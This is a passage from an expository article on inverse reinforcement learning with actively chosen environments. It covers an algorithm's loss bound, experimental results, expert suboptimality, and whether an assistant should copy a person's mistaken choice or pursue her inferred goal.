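where $\pi$ is the probability that she takes the bridge. A very safe bridge tells the learner little, because she hardly expects to fall. Neither does a very dangerous one, because she never uses it. If a fall is worth −10 and she knows the odds, the best bridge holds about 83 percent of the time. A trip there is about nine times as informative as one at 95 percent, so 100 trips would give a standard error of about 1.5 instead of 4.5.

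The best choice of environment depends on the reward the learner is trying to find, so the algorithm first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of that reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about features of the reward that are still uncertain, and updates its estimate after each round.

The guarantee covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the first phase uses no more than half of the $n$ rounds, and each round supplies a limited number $m$ of demonstrations, then with high probability the loss in the worst of the available environments is at most of the order of

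$$\frac{d_*\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The number $d_U$ counts the independent features of the reward that the environments can reveal between them, and $d_*$ is a related quantity that grows when the transitions are more random. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the loss. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase, whereas the corresponding bound for taking turns throughout has that number in place of $d_U$.

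In an environment outside the available set, a second term appears that more demonstrations can't reduce. It reflects features of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect the expert's choices in any of the available ones.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments. The table shows 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. Available environments differ from each other to a similar degree in the "evenly varied" sets, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some are similar to each other and others are unlike the rest.

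| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using varied environments matters most here, and choosing them carefully adds much only when some are redundant. In the last two rows, a reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, which weakens the usual argument for inferring rewards.

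Skipping the first phase gave the best results in both columns, although the proof requires that phase. Skipping it also worked better in a test with 100 random mazes, where active selection from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as alternating did after 100. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave open space, an expert who knows this wanders at random, which shows that she likes all the remaining cells equally.

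### What the expert has to know about each environment

All of this assumes that the expert plans optimally for whichever dynamics the learner picks, and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. Villin and colleagues state that their results extend to experts who plan suboptimally, with an additional error proportional to how far they fall short of the optimum.

That error could be large for a person who has just entered a new environment. Someone who hasn't yet discovered that a maze is unsolvable will walk towards the goal, and the learner may conclude that she likes the cells on the way. The bridge that holds 83 percent of the time is the most informative environment for a traveller who knows the odds. If the learner moves the traveller there but she still assumes 95 percent, she takes the bridge on 73 percent of trips instead of 20, and the learner wrongly infers that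 a fall is worth about +4.

Practice would help, but it would take up the time that active selection was supposed to save. In the experiments, the expert gave one demonstration per round, often in a different environment from the last. A person would need many more attempts to learn the odds in each environment. Telling her the odds would be faster, provided that she believed them.

### Her goal or her choice

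Suppose the learner has established that the traveller believes the bridge holds 95 percent of the time, that it really holds 80 percent of the time, and that a fall is worth −10 to her. The learner can either copy her choice and usually take the bridge, or pursue her goal under the real odds and take the road. De Font-Reaulx gives an easy case in which Ben wants tuna but picks up a can of anchovies, thinking it contains tuna. An assistant that copies him buys anchovies, which hardly anyone would defend. In a harder case, someone values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it barely affects his health. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help him smoke, and leaves the question open.

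Pursuing the goal is risky because it relies on the learner's account of her mistake. If she knows the real odds and a fall is worth +5 to her, taking the road leaves her 1 worse off per trip. If the learner is right about her mistake, taking the bridge leaves her 2 worse off. The road is the better choice on average if the learner is more than one-third confident that she is mistaken. If an outcome is serious or irreversible, the threshold could be much higher or lower.

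The choice also depends on how much the person has delegated. The assistance program for Lunar Lander took a middle course by carrying out what players expected their key presses to do and leaving the flying to them. Someone who asks for a route to work has presumably left the choice of road to the planner, but someone who asks for cigarettes has already made the choice, and overriding it needs a better justification than an inferred reward.

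Often the learner can tell her that the bridge fails on one crossing in five. If she believes this and a fall is worth −10 to her, she will switch to the road on most trips. If she already knew, she will carry on as before, and the learner will find out that its account of her was wrong without having made the choice for her.
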